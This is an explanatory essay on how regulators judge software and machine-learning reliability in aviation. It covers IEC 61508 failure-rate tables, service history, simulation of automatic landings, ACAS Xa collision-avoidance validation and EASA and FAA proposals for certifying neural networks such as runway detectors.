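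According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), large language models have cut the cost of writing programs so much that people are experimenting with many versions written to the same specification. Versions from the same model may well share more mistakes than those written by 27 students.

### The case for a software failure rate

Unlike DO-178C, the electronics standard IEC 61508 sets a range of acceptable failure rates for each of its four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. Annex D of Part 7 gives the failure-free history that existing software needs for each level. These are the figures for 95 percent confidence, as Daniels and Tudor reproduce them.

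| Level | Failures per demand | Failure-free demands | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |

The figures are the amounts of history that would be enough to show that software meets the strict end of each range. A tenth as much would be enough to show that it falls within the range.

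Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) defend this kind of evaluation in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* but think Annex D explains it badly. In their example, a customer has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to claim level 3. Ladkin and Littlewood would normally reject the claim. The logs support it only if future inputs will have the same distribution as past ones, and an operating system is unlikely to receive exactly the same sequence of inputs twice between start-up and shutdown.

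They insist that the distribution must be identical, because a single unusual input can cause a failure. Some software has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on, and in that mode it stops doing its normal job. If that combination never occurred in the old use but sometimes occurs in the new one, the failure-free history provides no evidence about the resulting failures. Developers may not know what their software depends on. In one case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not use GPS, but it stopped working properly soon after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

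Daniels and Tudor reject the model for most software, using the examples of the overflowing counter and the program that fails on 29 February. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that neither example meets the conditions for using the model. Testers must define a trial with a known starting state, and if they clear the memory before each trial, the counter's value can't carry over to the next. The leap-year program takes the date as an input, and testing gives no confidence about inputs that were never tested.

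Ladkin is right about the mathematics, and the answer to the counter works well for a reactor's shut-down system, which can restart from the same state after each demand. It works less well for software that runs continuously and has to remember earlier events. By the same reasoning, an AI model that handles each case separately is easier to evaluate than one that remembers earlier cases. The answer to the leap-year example requires testers to know every input that matters, and the GPS case shows that they may not.

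The two sides agree more than they appear to. Daniels and Tudor accept that the model may suit a simple software interlock with no memory, and Ladkin agrees that nobody should just look up a number in Annex D. They disagree mainly about how often real software meets the model's conditions.

### Changed versions and service history

Daniels and Tudor would let a maker keep the data from an earlier version if it can justify doing so. Chambers is stricter and holds that changing one line of code or one parameter in a neural network invalidates any claim based on safe operating hours. Chambers cites a 2019 outage at the internet company Cloudflare, in which one faulty firewall rule made a large part of the web unavailable.

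Restarting the count with each version limits what the maker of a frequently updated product can claim. Suppose 10,000 units run continuously and receive a new version every month. Each version accumulates about 7.3 million hours, and the strongest claim this can support at 95 percent confidence is one failure in 2.4 million hours. To claim one in 100 million hours, the maker would have to leave the software unchanged for more than three years.

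Restarting the count of operating hours from zero after every small change may waste useful evidence, but keeping all the old hours assumes that the change did no harm. In the discussion with Chambers, Strigini mentions later research that allows for changes to a system or its use. Even then, strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on how confident people were in the system before it went into operation.

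Similar problems arise when a manufacturer wants credit for a product's service history, meaning its record in use. The FAA's circular lets manufacturers cite comparable experience on other aircraft as evidence that equipment works properly, if they show that the experience is valid for the new installation. Daniels and Tudor describe strong lobbying to go further and accept software that wasn't developed to any safety standard, if its service history is long enough. RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have asked a joint committee to write guidance on commercial software, open-source software and service history.

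Daniels and Tudor argue that the move from Ariane 4 to Ariane 5 changed the rocket software's operational profile only slightly, but with catastrophic effect. Service history is most convincing when both the software version and its use stay the same, but manufacturers usually want credit for it when at least one has changed.

### Assuming a failure instead of estimating one

Regulators can also limit how much a safety case relies on software. Littlewood and Strigini cite 1991 draft guidance for the British nuclear industry. Under it, nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence. A plant that needs a lower risk must add separate protection. If software that fails on 1 in 10,000 demands is backed up by hardware that fails on 1 in 1,000, and the two fail independently, they will fail together on 1 demand in 10 million.

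The original 2006 edition of the medical software standard IEC 62304 required manufacturers to assume a 100 percent probability that software would fail if its failure could lead to a hazard. They then assigned the software to one of three safety classes, which determine how rigorously it must be developed, according to how severe the injury could be. The 2015 amendment kept the assumption but based the class on the risk that remains after accounting for protections outside the software. For example, if a mechanical limiter stops an infusion pump from delivering a dangerous dose, the pump's software may qualify for a lower class. The manufacturer then has to show that the limiter works, which is usually much easier than finding a failure rate for the software.

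## Automatic landing and collision avoidance: performance shown by simulation

Regulators don't assign a failure rate to aircraft software, but they accept one for the performance of some complete functions, including automatic landing and collision avoidance. When the equipment is working, much of the risk comes from events outside the aircraft, such as a gust of wind or another pilot's manoeuvre. Engineers can measure how often such events occur and simulate their effects millions of times.

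### Touchdown limits

An automatic landing system flies an airliner down a radio beam, raises its nose just above the runway and sets it down, even in fog. EASA's accuracy rule for these systems, CS AWO.A.ALS.106, requires landings outside certain limits to be "improbable" (EASA, 2022). EASA's guidance on compliance gives acceptable probabilities per landing, which may vary if a particular aircraft's characteristics justify it.

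| Outcome | Average | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 60 m past the start of the runway | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Touchdown more than 823 m past it | 10⁻⁶ | Not applicable |
| Touchdown more than 914 m past it | Not applicable | 10⁻⁵ |
| Outer landing gear more than 21 m from the centre line | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Load on the structure above its design limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

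The sideways limit leaves 1.5 metres between the outer wheels and the edge of a standard 45-metre runway.

In the average column, every variable follows its expected distribution, including the aircraft's weight and balance, the wind and the guidance signal. In the limit column, one variable stays at its worst value while the others vary as expected. (If that variable is the wind, EASA adjusts the average figure for how common such a wind is.) Suppose 1 landing in 1,000 takes place at the least favourable weight, and 1 in 2,000 of those is too short. These landings add only 0.5 short landings per million to the average, so the system could still meet the average requirement. But at that weight, short landings are 50 times as frequent as the limit column allows. A system can therefore fail the limit requirement even if it meets the average one, although the limit column doesn't cover landings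 in which two variables are at their worst together.

These probabilities are much higher than one in a billion because most of the outcomes do not necessarily cause an accident. An aircraft that touches down 850 metres along a 3,000-metre runway has landed beyond the limit but still has more than two kilometres to stop.

The figures also exclude equipment failures. EASA's *CS-AWO Issue 2* requires manufacturers to assess those separately, under the European counterpart of section 25.1309, so they still need the fault trees and development assurance described earlier. Automatic landing must be at least as safe as manual landing, and manufacturers may not average its risk over manual landings. Without this rule, if 1 landing in 100 were automatic, a manufacturer could present one bad automatic landing in 10,000 as one in a million landings.

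### From 100 test landings to one in a million

Manufacturers typically make about 100 test landings. If all 100 are within the limits, the rule of three puts the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of landings outside them at about 3 percent. The rate required in the average column is about 30,000 times lower. Showing this by test flights alone would take about three million landings, all within the limits, or 820 years at ten landings a day. Simulation has to cover the remaining four to five orders of magnitude, and the test landings mainly serve to check the simulation.

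Manufacturers need not invent the conditions they simulate. EASA's *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for All-weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022) contains models of the wind and the guidance signals. In one of them, the crosswind averages zero with a standard deviation of 7 knots, and the wind along the runway averages a 7.5-knot headwind. The wind speed u at a height of z metres depends on U, the speed at 10 metres:

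u = U × (0.57 + 0.43 log₁₀ z).

A 20-knot wind at 10 metres is therefore nearly 29 knots at 100 metres, so the wind drops by nearly 9 knots as the aircraft descends between those heights. The model also adds turbulence that increases with wind speed. The signal models for the better grades of radio beam offset the beam's centre from the runway's centre line by a random distance with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres.

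The wind distribution comes from about 2,000 landings by UK airlines around the world. By the rule of three, winds stronger than any in that sample could occur on as many as 1 landing in 670, far more often than one in a million. EASA reduces this problem by requiring the flight manual to state the system's approved wind limits.

A plain simulation would need the same three million landings. Mumm, Löbl and Holzapfel (2016), in *Failure Probability Analysis of an Automatic Landing System*, used a faster method for a small aircraft. One of their concerns was the crab angle, the angle between the aircraft's nose and the runway at touchdown. They simulated 500 landings and found the crab angle that the worst tenth exceeded. They then simulated 500 more under conditions that produced angles at least that large, found the worst tenth of those, and repeated the process. After six such steps the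 probability is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶.

The angle with a one-in-a-million chance of being exceeded was 2.5 degrees, half the permitted 5 degrees. The method needed only a few thousand simulated landings, but the probability estimate had a standard error of about 35 percent. The simulation limited the average wind to 5 knots, so the result applies only to light winds. The team had yet to study stronger winds, further sensor errors and uncertainty in the aerodynamics.

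### Why the simulation is credible and what could make it wrong

Flight tests record the touchdown point, sink rate and sideways error of each landing as well as whether it passed, and engineers can compare these measurements with the simulator's predictions for the same weight and wind. The same equations of motion also apply to the aircraft in calm and windy weather. If the simulator predicts landings correctly across the approved range of conditions, engineers have good reason to trust its results for combinations that nobody has flown. Developers who simulate the users of an AI model have no comparable equations for how its answers will change with the input.

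Small errors in a simulation still matter a great deal when the probability being estimated is one in a million. Suppose sideways errors follow a bell curve centred on the runway, and exactly one simulated landing in a million falls outside the limit. If the real spread is 15 percent wider than the simulated one, about 21 landings in a million will fall outside the limit. A sample of 100 landings can't reliably rule out an error of that size. Manufacturers therefore need a margin like the one Mumm and colleagues found for the crab angle, so that a slightly wrong simulation doesn't change the conclusion.

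Omitting a variable from the simulation could be a more serious problem. Many systems use a radio altimeter, which measures height above whatever is directly below, to determine when to raise the nose. EASA found airports with a 6-metre sea wall just before the runway and others with a steep hill leading up to it. A simulation over flat ground would not show how the system responds to these features, even after three million landings. EASA therefore asks manufacturers to investigate the ground profile. They must also test foreseeable errors in flight, such as approaching 5 knots too slowly or 10 knots too fast.

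The simulation could also be wrong about conditions beyond those flown, so EASA restricts how far manufacturers can extrapolate. Test flights should reach the full steady wind used in the simulation. If the wind isn't strong enough during testing, EASA may accept four landings in at least 80 percent of that wind. The manufacturer must then show that the simulator matches those landings and that the system still has margin at the full wind speed.

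For high-altitude airports, where thinner air makes aircraft land faster, EASA publishes a table of how much elevation a simulation may add.

| Elevation of the test landings | Highest elevation the manufacturer may claim | Added by simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 5,500 ft | 5,500 ft |
| 3,000 ft | 7,000 ft | 4,000 ft |
| 5,000 ft | 8,000 ft | 3,000 ft |
| 9,000 ft | 10,000 ft | 1,000 ft |
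| 11,000 ft | 11,000 ft | None |

Typically, 10 to 15 landings at the test elevation are enough to check the simulator. The air on the test day must not be more favourable than standard conditions, and the simulation must include temperatures up to 40°C above standard. A table like this is possible because elevation is a single number with a well-understood effect on flight. A similar table for AI would be hard to write because there is no agreed measure of how far a new input lies from the inputs the model's developers tested.

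EASA also accepts a different kind of test for displays that guide a pilot through a manual landing. If the total wind is the most critical factor, the manufacturer may have pilots fly 80 simulator approaches at the wind limit, with the wind from eight directions. Pilots may abandon the landing in no more than 20 percent of them. This tests robustness in the worst permitted wind. It can't support a claim of a one-in-a-million failure rate, because even 80 successes would only bound the rate at about 3.7 percent.

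### Collision avoidance from an optimised table

Collision-avoidance systems are the last protection when air traffic control and pilots have failed to keep two aircraft apart. The established system, TCAS, tracks nearby aircraft and, less than a minute before a possible collision, tells the pilot to climb, descend or level off. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the rate of mid-air collisions involving jet airliners at about one in 650 million flight hours. The world's jets fly a little over 75 million hours a year, so this is about one collision every nine years, which is too rare for anyone to compare two collision-avoidance systems by waiting for accidents.

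TCAS relies on rules that engineers wrote by hand, and it projects both aircraft along straight lines. As traffic grew, it gave too many unnecessary alerts, and changing one rule could have unpredictable effects elsewhere. The FAA therefore funded a replacement, ACAS X, in which a computer calculates a table of costs for every advisory in every situation. For the airliner version, ACAS Xa, a situation s consists of the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. The expected cost of giving advisory a in situation s is

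Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′).

Here c is the immediate cost, which is very large for a collision and small for giving, strengthening or reversing an advisory. P is the probability that situation s′ comes next, allowing for random accelerations and a delay before the pilot responds. The last term is the cost of the best advisory a′ in that next situation, and the sum covers every possible next situation. The computer starts at the moment of possible collision, where the outcomes are known, and works backwards.

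In flight, sensor errors leave the exact situation uncertain. For each possible advisory, ACAS X averages the penalties over the situations that fit its measurements, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the advisory with the lowest average penalty. As a result, when two aircraft are flying level at nearly the same altitude, ACAS X may wait until it is clearer which will pass above the other.

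Every alert carries a penalty, so the table allows a little collision risk in return for fewer alerts. This trade-off can improve safety, because pilots who receive many unnecessary alerts may start to ignore them. But the table is optimal only for the penalties and probabilities its designers chose. They spent 15 months alternating between adjustments and simulation tests, which needed a more realistic model of how aircraft behave.

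### Encounter models and the risk ratio

An encounter model is a statistical model of how two aircraft move when they come close together. For the American model, researchers collected nine months of radar tracks from most of the continental United States. They fitted one probability network to the aircraft's starting positions and speeds, and another to how these change from one moment to the next. These networks preserve relationships in the data, such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster. A computer can then generate as many new encounters as a test needs.

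EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes a similar model for Europe. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, found 22,876 encounters suitable for the safety model in over 12 million flight hours of radar data. It removed the effects of recorded TCAS advisories so the simulated pilots wouldn't already be avoiding each other. It also made every simulated pair pass within 500 feet horizontally, which left vertical separation as the only protection.

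The resulting tests represented about 30 billion flight hours, 2,500 times as many as the radar data covered, and took about three months of cloud computing. The extra hours contain no new information about how pilots fly. They reduce random error in the simulation results but don't correct any error in the encounter model.

The usual measure of safety in these tests is the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Katz and colleagues report that fewer than 1 in 10 of these would be actual collisions. The risk ratio compares their frequency with and without the system:

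risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) ÷ P(near mid-air collision without it).

Each simulated encounter counts in proportion to a weight from the encounter model (*Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, 2022). The same study tested a system that told pilots to change speed. On its own, that system had a risk ratio 6 to 69 times as high as those of systems that used turns or vertical manoeuvres.

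MIT Lincoln Laboratory calculated these risk ratios for the current version of TCAS:

- 1.59 percent when both aircraft have TCAS and both pilots follow it
- 9.61 percent when one of the two pilots doesn't respond
- 12.29 percent when the other aircraft has no TCAS.

One unresponsive pilot makes the risk six times as high, so a risk ratio is incomplete without the assumptions about how pilots respond. EUROCONTROL's standard simulated pilot responds after five seconds and then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute. EUROCONTROL also ran tests in which one pilot ignored every advisory. Boeing's assessment of the 737 MAX relied on pilots responding as expected, whereas these tests measured what happens when one pilot does not.

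A system can also have a low risk ratio and still cause new near-collisions. If 100 near-collisions would occur without a system, and it prevents 98 but causes 3 new ones, 5 occur in total and its risk ratio is 5 percent. EUROCONTROL therefore reports the near-collisions a system causes separately from those it fails to prevent.

### The evidence behind ACAS Xa

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces FAA results comparing ACAS Xa with TCAS. The size of the improvement depends heavily on the encounters in the test. ACAS Xa had 17 percent fewer near-collisions than TCAS on 75 million encounters from one set, about 20 percent fewer on six million from the American encounter model, and 54 percent fewer on 100,000 from a third set. The third set consisted of vertical chases, in which two aircraft climb or descend together, a pattern that had caused particular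 trouble for an earlier version of TCAS.

In EUROCONTROL's tests, ACAS Xa reduced the risk by 16 to 24 percent when pilots followed their advisories and by about 47 percent when one pilot didn't. It also gave about 60 percent fewer advisories. EUROCONTROL put both systems through identical encounters, which removes much of the random variation between them and so reduces the large sample a comparison usually needs. It aimed for 95 percent confidence and reached more than 99 percent on many measures, though limited computing resources left some below the target.

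ACAS Xa was worse than TCAS in some respects. When both aircraft had collision avoidance, TCAS was slightly more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet. ACAS Xa also gave advisories in only 85 percent of very close encounters, compared with 97 percent for TCAS. European criteria from 2015 had made at least 95 percent an absolute requirement for ACAS Xa.

EUROCONTROL still recommended acceptance. The missed advisories were all in encounters where the aircraft converged very slowly, and its simulations showed no loss of safety from them. The criteria were also written to guide development rather than to decide on deployment. This reasoning is sensible because the number of advisories measures safety only indirectly, and the direct measure had improved. But an acceptance criterion gives less protection if the evaluator can reinterpret it after seeing the results.

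During development, the ACAS Xa team also flew 279 scripted encounters, which were too few to demonstrate the system's safety but useful for correcting the simulator. Airline pilots then flew with the system for nine months, which led to changes in its traffic alerts and tracking.

Lee and colleagues searched for failures in a prototype. Their program adjusted the simulated pilots' movements to find the most likely sequence of events leading to a near-collision. It found a near-collision in 18 of 100 starting situations. In some, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after the advisory but before the pilots had responded, so an aircraft told to climb was by then below the other one. The 18 percent does not estimate the failure rate, because the program was designed to find failures and some of the sequences it found were extremely unlikely. The developers used these cases to improve the system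 and judge the remaining risk. Researchers have since extended the technique to automated driving and large language models.

RTCA, the publisher of DO-178C, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. Its standard for ACAS Xa, DO-385A, includes the alerting logic as computer code, and the FAA's order TSO-C219 tells manufacturers how to build compliant equipment. Because all manufacturers implement the same logic and table, one set of simulations can support every product. FlightGlobal reported that European Union law now allows ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS on aircraft authorised to carry more than 19 passengers. When EUROCONTROL published its guide to these systems, none of the other new versions, which include ones for drones and helicopters, had approval for European airspace.

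### Encounters that the models miss

An encounter model describes the traffic in its data, so it can become outdated as traffic changes. Earlier European models used radar data from 2006 or before. Controllers in Maastricht later noticed aircraft flying higher and airlines descending more slowly than expected. More direct routes also increased the number of navigation points in their system from about 2,000 to nearly 9,000 in ten years. The newer model uses data from 2015 and 2016, plus one day in 2018, and does not predict future traffic. EUROCONTROL argued in 2022 that total traffic was still comparable to the traffic in that data because of the pandemic. That argument weakens as traffic grows and routes change.

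Models also differ between regions. MIT Lincoln Laboratory found that its American model gave lower risk ratios than a European one but a higher overall rate of near-collisions. A system could therefore appear more effective in the airspace where more near-collisions remain. This is why EUROCONTROL repeated the American tests with European encounters.

Some encounters are too rare to model from data. Fewer than 1 percent of advisories involve two other aircraft, and EUROCONTROL had too few European examples to build a reliable model. It relied instead on American simulations of typical and especially difficult cases. For new kinds of aircraft, such as air taxis, there may be no radar data at all. Katz and colleagues write that modellers must then use expert knowledge, so the result depends on how well the experts predict how people will fly these aircraft.

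In January 2025, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, even though TCAS worked as intended. Katz and colleagues cite the accident as a reason to extend collision avoidance to helicopters with another version of ACAS X. A system can have a low average risk ratio and still be unable to prevent a collision in some encounters, even when it works correctly.

EUROCONTROL cautions that a search that finds no weaknesses in ACAS Xa makes them less likely but doesn't prove that none exist. It recommends monitoring the system throughout its service life, partly because some parts were tested much more than others. The logic that chooses advisories was tested on the equivalent of billions of flight hours, but the part that tracks other aircraft was tested on only tens of thousands of hours of data. Two recent faults in the tracking part of TCAS equipment got through careful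 testing before release and took more than a year to find and correct.

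## Machine learning in aircraft: what European and US authorities propose to accept

Today's automatic landing systems follow a radio beam to the runway. A neural network could help by finding the runway in camera images. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights, often millions, which a computer adjusts until the outputs match a set of examples. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw wrote in *ML meets aerospace* (2024) that commercial aircraft had no AI components, even in their entertainment systems. EASA and the FAA are now working out what evidence they would need to approve the first ones.

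### Why the existing methods do not fit

Under DO-178C, manufacturers link each requirement to the lines of code that implement it and to the tests of that code. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) explain in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* that this doesn't work for a neural network, because its weights come from examples and no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

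Measuring how much of the program the tests have executed doesn't help either. In ordinary software, this can reveal code that no test has run. But *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so one test can reach 100 percent coverage.

The methods for hardware fit no better, because a trained network, like other software, doesn't wear out. Its errors depend on the input, for example whether the runway is covered in snow or has the sun behind it.

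Ordinary software fails because of mistakes that somebody could find and correct, but developers expect even a well-trained network to get some images wrong. The network's error rate is therefore much easier to measure than that of flight-control software, and EASA proposes to use the measured rate in the safety assessment.

### EASA's learning assurance

The most detailed European proposals are in the second issue of EASA's AI concept paper, published in March 2024. Its central idea is learning assurance, the counterpart of development assurance for systems that learn from data. The manufacturer plans and records how it will find errors in the data and the training process. It must also show that the model performs well enough on inputs it wasn't trained on.

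Developers divide their data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to compare versions of the model. They keep the test set separate until they have chosen a version. They then convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because the conversion can change its behaviour. EASA will not yet accept a model that continues to learn in service.

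The second issue covers AI that assists people or works with them under their supervision. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue, which adds systems that operate with little or no human involvement and models trained by trial and error.

EASA's concept papers are guidance. In November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act, EASA began turning them into formal specifications with a proposal called NPA 2025-07. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the framework to each field of aviation. It had not appeared in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* by 28 April 2026. In a conference paper that September, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 and the third issue as proposals. EASA plans to set special conditions project by project for the first applications.

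### The operational design domain and the data

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a model is supposed to work. For a runway detector, it might specify ranges for the distance to the runway, the angle of descent, the weather, the time of day and the amount of camera blur. An operational profile also includes how often each condition occurs, and calculating a failure rate requires both the conditions and their frequencies.

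EASA wants the data to be complete, with examples from every part of the domain. One way to check this is to divide each condition into ranges and count the examples in every combination. Ten conditions with five ranges each give almost 10 million combinations. Durand and colleagues had about 36,000 images for their runway detector, which would leave more than 99 percent of those combinations empty. EASA acknowledges that judging completeness usually takes a lot of expert work.

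The data should also be representative, with each condition appearing as often as it does in real use. This can conflict with completeness, because developers often collect extra examples of rare conditions. Suppose fog affects 1 percent of approaches but half of the test images, and the model gets 2 percent of foggy images wrong and 0.01 percent of the others. The raw error rate is about 1 percent, but it falls to about 0.03 percent when weighted by the real frequency of fog. The weighted rate is the right measure of average risk, but the error rate for a pilot landing in fog is still 2 percent.

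The manufacturer also has to detect inputs from outside the domain and keep the aircraft safe when they occur. This is fairly simple for a few sensor readings and much harder for images. A paper from the German Aerospace Center, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), proposes a method for defining the domain because developers have no further guidance.

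### Generalisation bounds

A model usually makes fewer errors on its training examples than on new inputs. The difference is the generalisation gap, and EASA asks manufacturers for a generalisation bound, an upper limit on that gap with a stated confidence. Its concept paper gives this formula as an example:

gap < √{[d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)] / n}.

Here n is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible a type of model is. It is the largest number of examples that this type of model could fit perfectly however they were labelled "yes" or "no". A straight line on a sheet of paper has a VC dimension of 3, because it can separate three suitably placed points however they are labelled, but no set of four.

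Suppose a simple model has a VC dimension of 10 and its developers train it on 10,000 examples. At 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05.

- The first term is 10 × ln(2,000), or about 76.
- The second is ln(20), or about 3.
- The bound is √(79 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.089.

If the model gets 1 percent of its training examples wrong, its error rate on new inputs should therefore be below 9.9 percent.

The bound is much looser for a large network. A VC dimension of one million would not be unusual for a network that processes images. With a million training examples, the bound is 83 percentage points, which is useless. With 100 million examples it is still 23 points, and reducing it to one point would take about 124 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that bounds of this kind are often too loose for neural networks, though it leaves room for better ones.

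The bound is loose because the developers use the same examples to choose the weights and to measure the error. It therefore has to hold for every model that the training could have produced. A test set comes into use only after the weights are fixed, so the calculation has to cover just one model. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality then gives

gap < √[ln(1/δ) / 2n],

where n is now the number of independent test examples and the gap is between the error rates in the test and in use. With 10,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, the limit is 1.2 percentage points, however many weights the network has. If the model makes no errors in the test, the rule of three gives an even tighter limit of 0.03 percent on the error rate itself.

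EASA accepts this alternative, but the developers have to collect a large extra dataset and avoid using it to improve the model. Suppose they test 20 versions that all just miss the requirement, each with a 5 percent chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 64 percent. EASA warns that developers who change the model after a test may have to collect a new test set. Durand and colleagues suggest that a separate certification team keep the test images and give developers only a general description of the failures.

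Both calculations assume that future inputs will resemble the data, and both limit only the average error. EASA therefore also asks manufacturers to find the parts of the domain where errors concentrate and deal with those parts separately.

### From wrong images to failed approaches

The runway detector in Durand and colleagues' paper was for Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft. A neural network finds the corners of the runway in each image. Conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position, tracks the corners from one image to the next and checks the results. The safety analysis allowed the detector to fail on at most 1 in 10,000 approaches.

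The test set had 3,488 images from nine flights. Suppose the detector got all of them right. If the images were independent, the 95 percent upper limit on the error rate would be about 1 in 1,160. But images from one flight share the same weather, light and camera. If the detector always got either every image from a flight right or every one wrong, the test would amount to nine trials, and the upper limit would be 28 percent. Even with a correlation of 0.1 between images from the same flight, the 3,488 images would carry only about as much information as 88 independent ones.

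Supporting the target directly would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure. Xwing's cargo airline made more than 400 flights a week, so with a camera on every aircraft it could record that many in about 75 weeks. Developers can run recorded images through a later version of the model, so they don't lose all their data when they update it, as they would with operating hours. But the recordings become less useful as a test if developers use the results to make changes.

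Durand and colleagues used simulated images instead. Their program varied the distance and descent angle, concentrated on positions near the boundary between success and failure, and weighted the results by how likely each position was. They stopped the search early to show what an applicant could do after missing the target. The estimated failure probability was 5.8 in 1,000, or 58 times the limit. One remedy they suggest is using the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, but something else would then have to guide the aircraft to that point.

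They compare this estimate directly with the limit per approach. But each simulated test used a single image from one position, so the estimate is closer to a failure rate per image. Converting it to a rate per approach requires knowing how the errors cluster.

Suppose the detector gets 1 image in 1,000 wrong and processes 1,200 images on each approach. The tracking software can filter out a brief error, but ten errors in a row produce a dangerously wrong position.

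| How the errors occur | Approaches with a dangerous error |
|---|---|
| Independently | About 1 in 10²⁷ |
| In runs of 20 images | About 1 in 17 |
| On every image of an affected approach | 1 in 1,000 |

All three detectors have the same error rate per image. To tell them apart, the manufacturer has to test complete sequences of images and count failed approaches.

### The value of an independent monitor

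Suppose tests of complete approaches show a dangerous error on 1 approach in 1,000. A monitor that catches 95 percent of these errors would reduce the rate of undetected errors to 1 in 20,000 approaches, which meets Xwing's target. This assumes that the aircraft can safely abandon the approach or switch to other guidance when the monitor rejects the detector's output.

The 95 percent has to apply to the errors the detector actually makes. Xwing's monitor checks, among other things, whether the network's confidence is high, whether the corners form a plausible shape and whether the estimated position suddenly jumps. If the detector mistook a taxiway for the runway, its output might pass all three checks, because a taxiway is also long and straight and stays in one place. A comparison with satellite navigation would be more likely to catch the error.

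Showing a 95 percent catch rate with 95 percent confidence requires catching 59 dangerous errors out of 59. If one occurs every 1,000 approaches, collecting 59 takes about 59,000 approaches, more than the 30,000 needed to test the target directly. The manufacturer can create artificial errors instead, but then has to argue that they are as hard to catch as real ones.

The result can then go into a fault tree. Suppose a crash requires an uncaught detector error and the loss of satellite navigation on the same approach, and satellite navigation fails on 1 approach in 100,000. If the two are independent, the probability of a crash is

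10⁻³ × 0.05 × 10⁻⁵ = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per landing.

On two-hour flights this is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, although the FAA applies its limit per flight to dangers that exist only at landing. Both figures are below the limit of one in a billion. But if the monitor depends on satellite navigation, it stops working when the signal is lost. The factor of 0.05 then no longer applies, and the probability rises to 10⁻⁸ per flight, ten times the limit. EASA asks manufacturers to check that supposedly independent components have uncorrelated errors.

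### The FAA's roadmap and the joint standard

The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and equipment makers, the roadmap contains principles rather than detailed certification rules. The FAA wants to start with low-risk uses and models that have stopped learning. It also wants to agree on the evidence for each project before it writes general guidance.

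In an early project, Collins Aerospace developed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the software is at level D, the lowest level with any safety effect. The FAA and Collins agreed on how to show that the network complies with existing rules. Because the network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, that algorithm can supply correct answers for a very large number of tests. No such algorithm exists for photographs of runways, so people have to label them.

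The FAA also supports a more general approach called Overarching Properties. As Luettig and colleagues describe it, an applicant argues that the specified behaviour is what people want, that the system behaves as specified in foreseeable conditions, and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm. The applicant can propose its own evidence for each point.

Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983. Like EASA's guidance, it sets out a process for preparing data and for training, testing and installing a model. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that its first release was scheduled for mid-2026 and would cover only levels C and D, because the committee had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

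EASA worried that the draft would arrive too late to support the European rules. The FAA thought the draft focused too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for the model's expected error, the confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to small changes in input and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. It then expects them to show that the installed system meets those requirements. For ordinary software, the FAA relies much more on records of the development process.

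### What the measured error rate counts for

EASA's second concept paper would let a manufacturer convert a model's measured error rate into a failure probability for the safety assessment. The estimate must be conservative, with a margin for the generalisation gap. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that connecting probabilities from machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging" and needs more research.

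The manufacturer must do all the work on data, training and testing even if the error rate is low. However well an AI component performs in tests, EASA will initially reject it if it contains anything at level A or B, the levels for software whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

Monitors and backup systems can reduce the calculated risk, but not the assurance work required on the AI component. In a conventional system, a manufacturer can sometimes develop two independent parts to a lower assurance level because both would have to fail. EASA doesn't yet allow this for the parts inside an AI component.

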